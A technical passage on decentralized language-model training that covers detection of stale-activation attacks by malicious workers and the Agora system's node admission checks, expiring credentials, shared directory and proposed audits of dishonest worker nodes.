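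Stale messages are among the attacks SENTINEL is meant to detect. When malicious workers sent activations from 100 steps earlier without any checks in place, the loss rose to 7.68. Activations are specific to a batch of text, so old ones are useless for the next batch. A trigger rule that reuses the last message therefore doesn't suit the links between pipeline stages. Workers within a stage could still use such a rule to decide when to exchange gradients or weights.

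### Agora: checking who takes part

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ran such a pipeline in the open. It trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter language model, over 40 days on 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics processors connected over the internet. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, so the operator constantly had to distinguish departures from faults.

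A central service, the Authorizer, can apply four kinds of checks before a node joins:

- Capability: the node has enough memory, bandwidth and speed for its task.
- Integrity: it runs an unmodified copy of the training software.
- Reachability: other nodes can connect to it.
- Accountability: it has an identity that the operator can ban.

An admitted node gets a signed credential that expires after a short time. Other nodes can verify the credential without contacting the Authorizer, and the operator can expel a node by not renewing its credential.

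Workers also announce themselves about every 30 seconds in a directory that all nodes share. The announcements expire, so a node that crashes or leaves soon disappears from the directory. The directory keeps no history, so a Health Monitor saves regular snapshots of it. The monitor also compares the announcements with the list of admitted nodes and accepts progress reports only from nodes with the right signature.

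All of this establishes only which workers are present. Avraham and colleagues state that the operator has no direct way to confirm that a node is doing its assigned work. The integrity check applies when a node joins, and someone who controls the machine might find a way to change the program later. Workers also report how many examples they have processed. Because this number determines their weight when the workers in a stage average their parameters, a dishonest worker has a reason to exaggerate it.

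Agora's design would make audits fairly easy to add. Programs called trainers pass every batch from stage to stage, so they can count the examples each worker receives. They also keep the inputs to each stage until the backward pass. If the operator runs the trainers, one of them could occasionally send the same input to two workers in a stage and compare their outputs. Doing this for 2% of the inputs would add about 2% to the computation. The comparison would have to allow for more than rounding errors, because workers in the same stage average only 5% of their parameters every 20 steps and their models drift apart in between.
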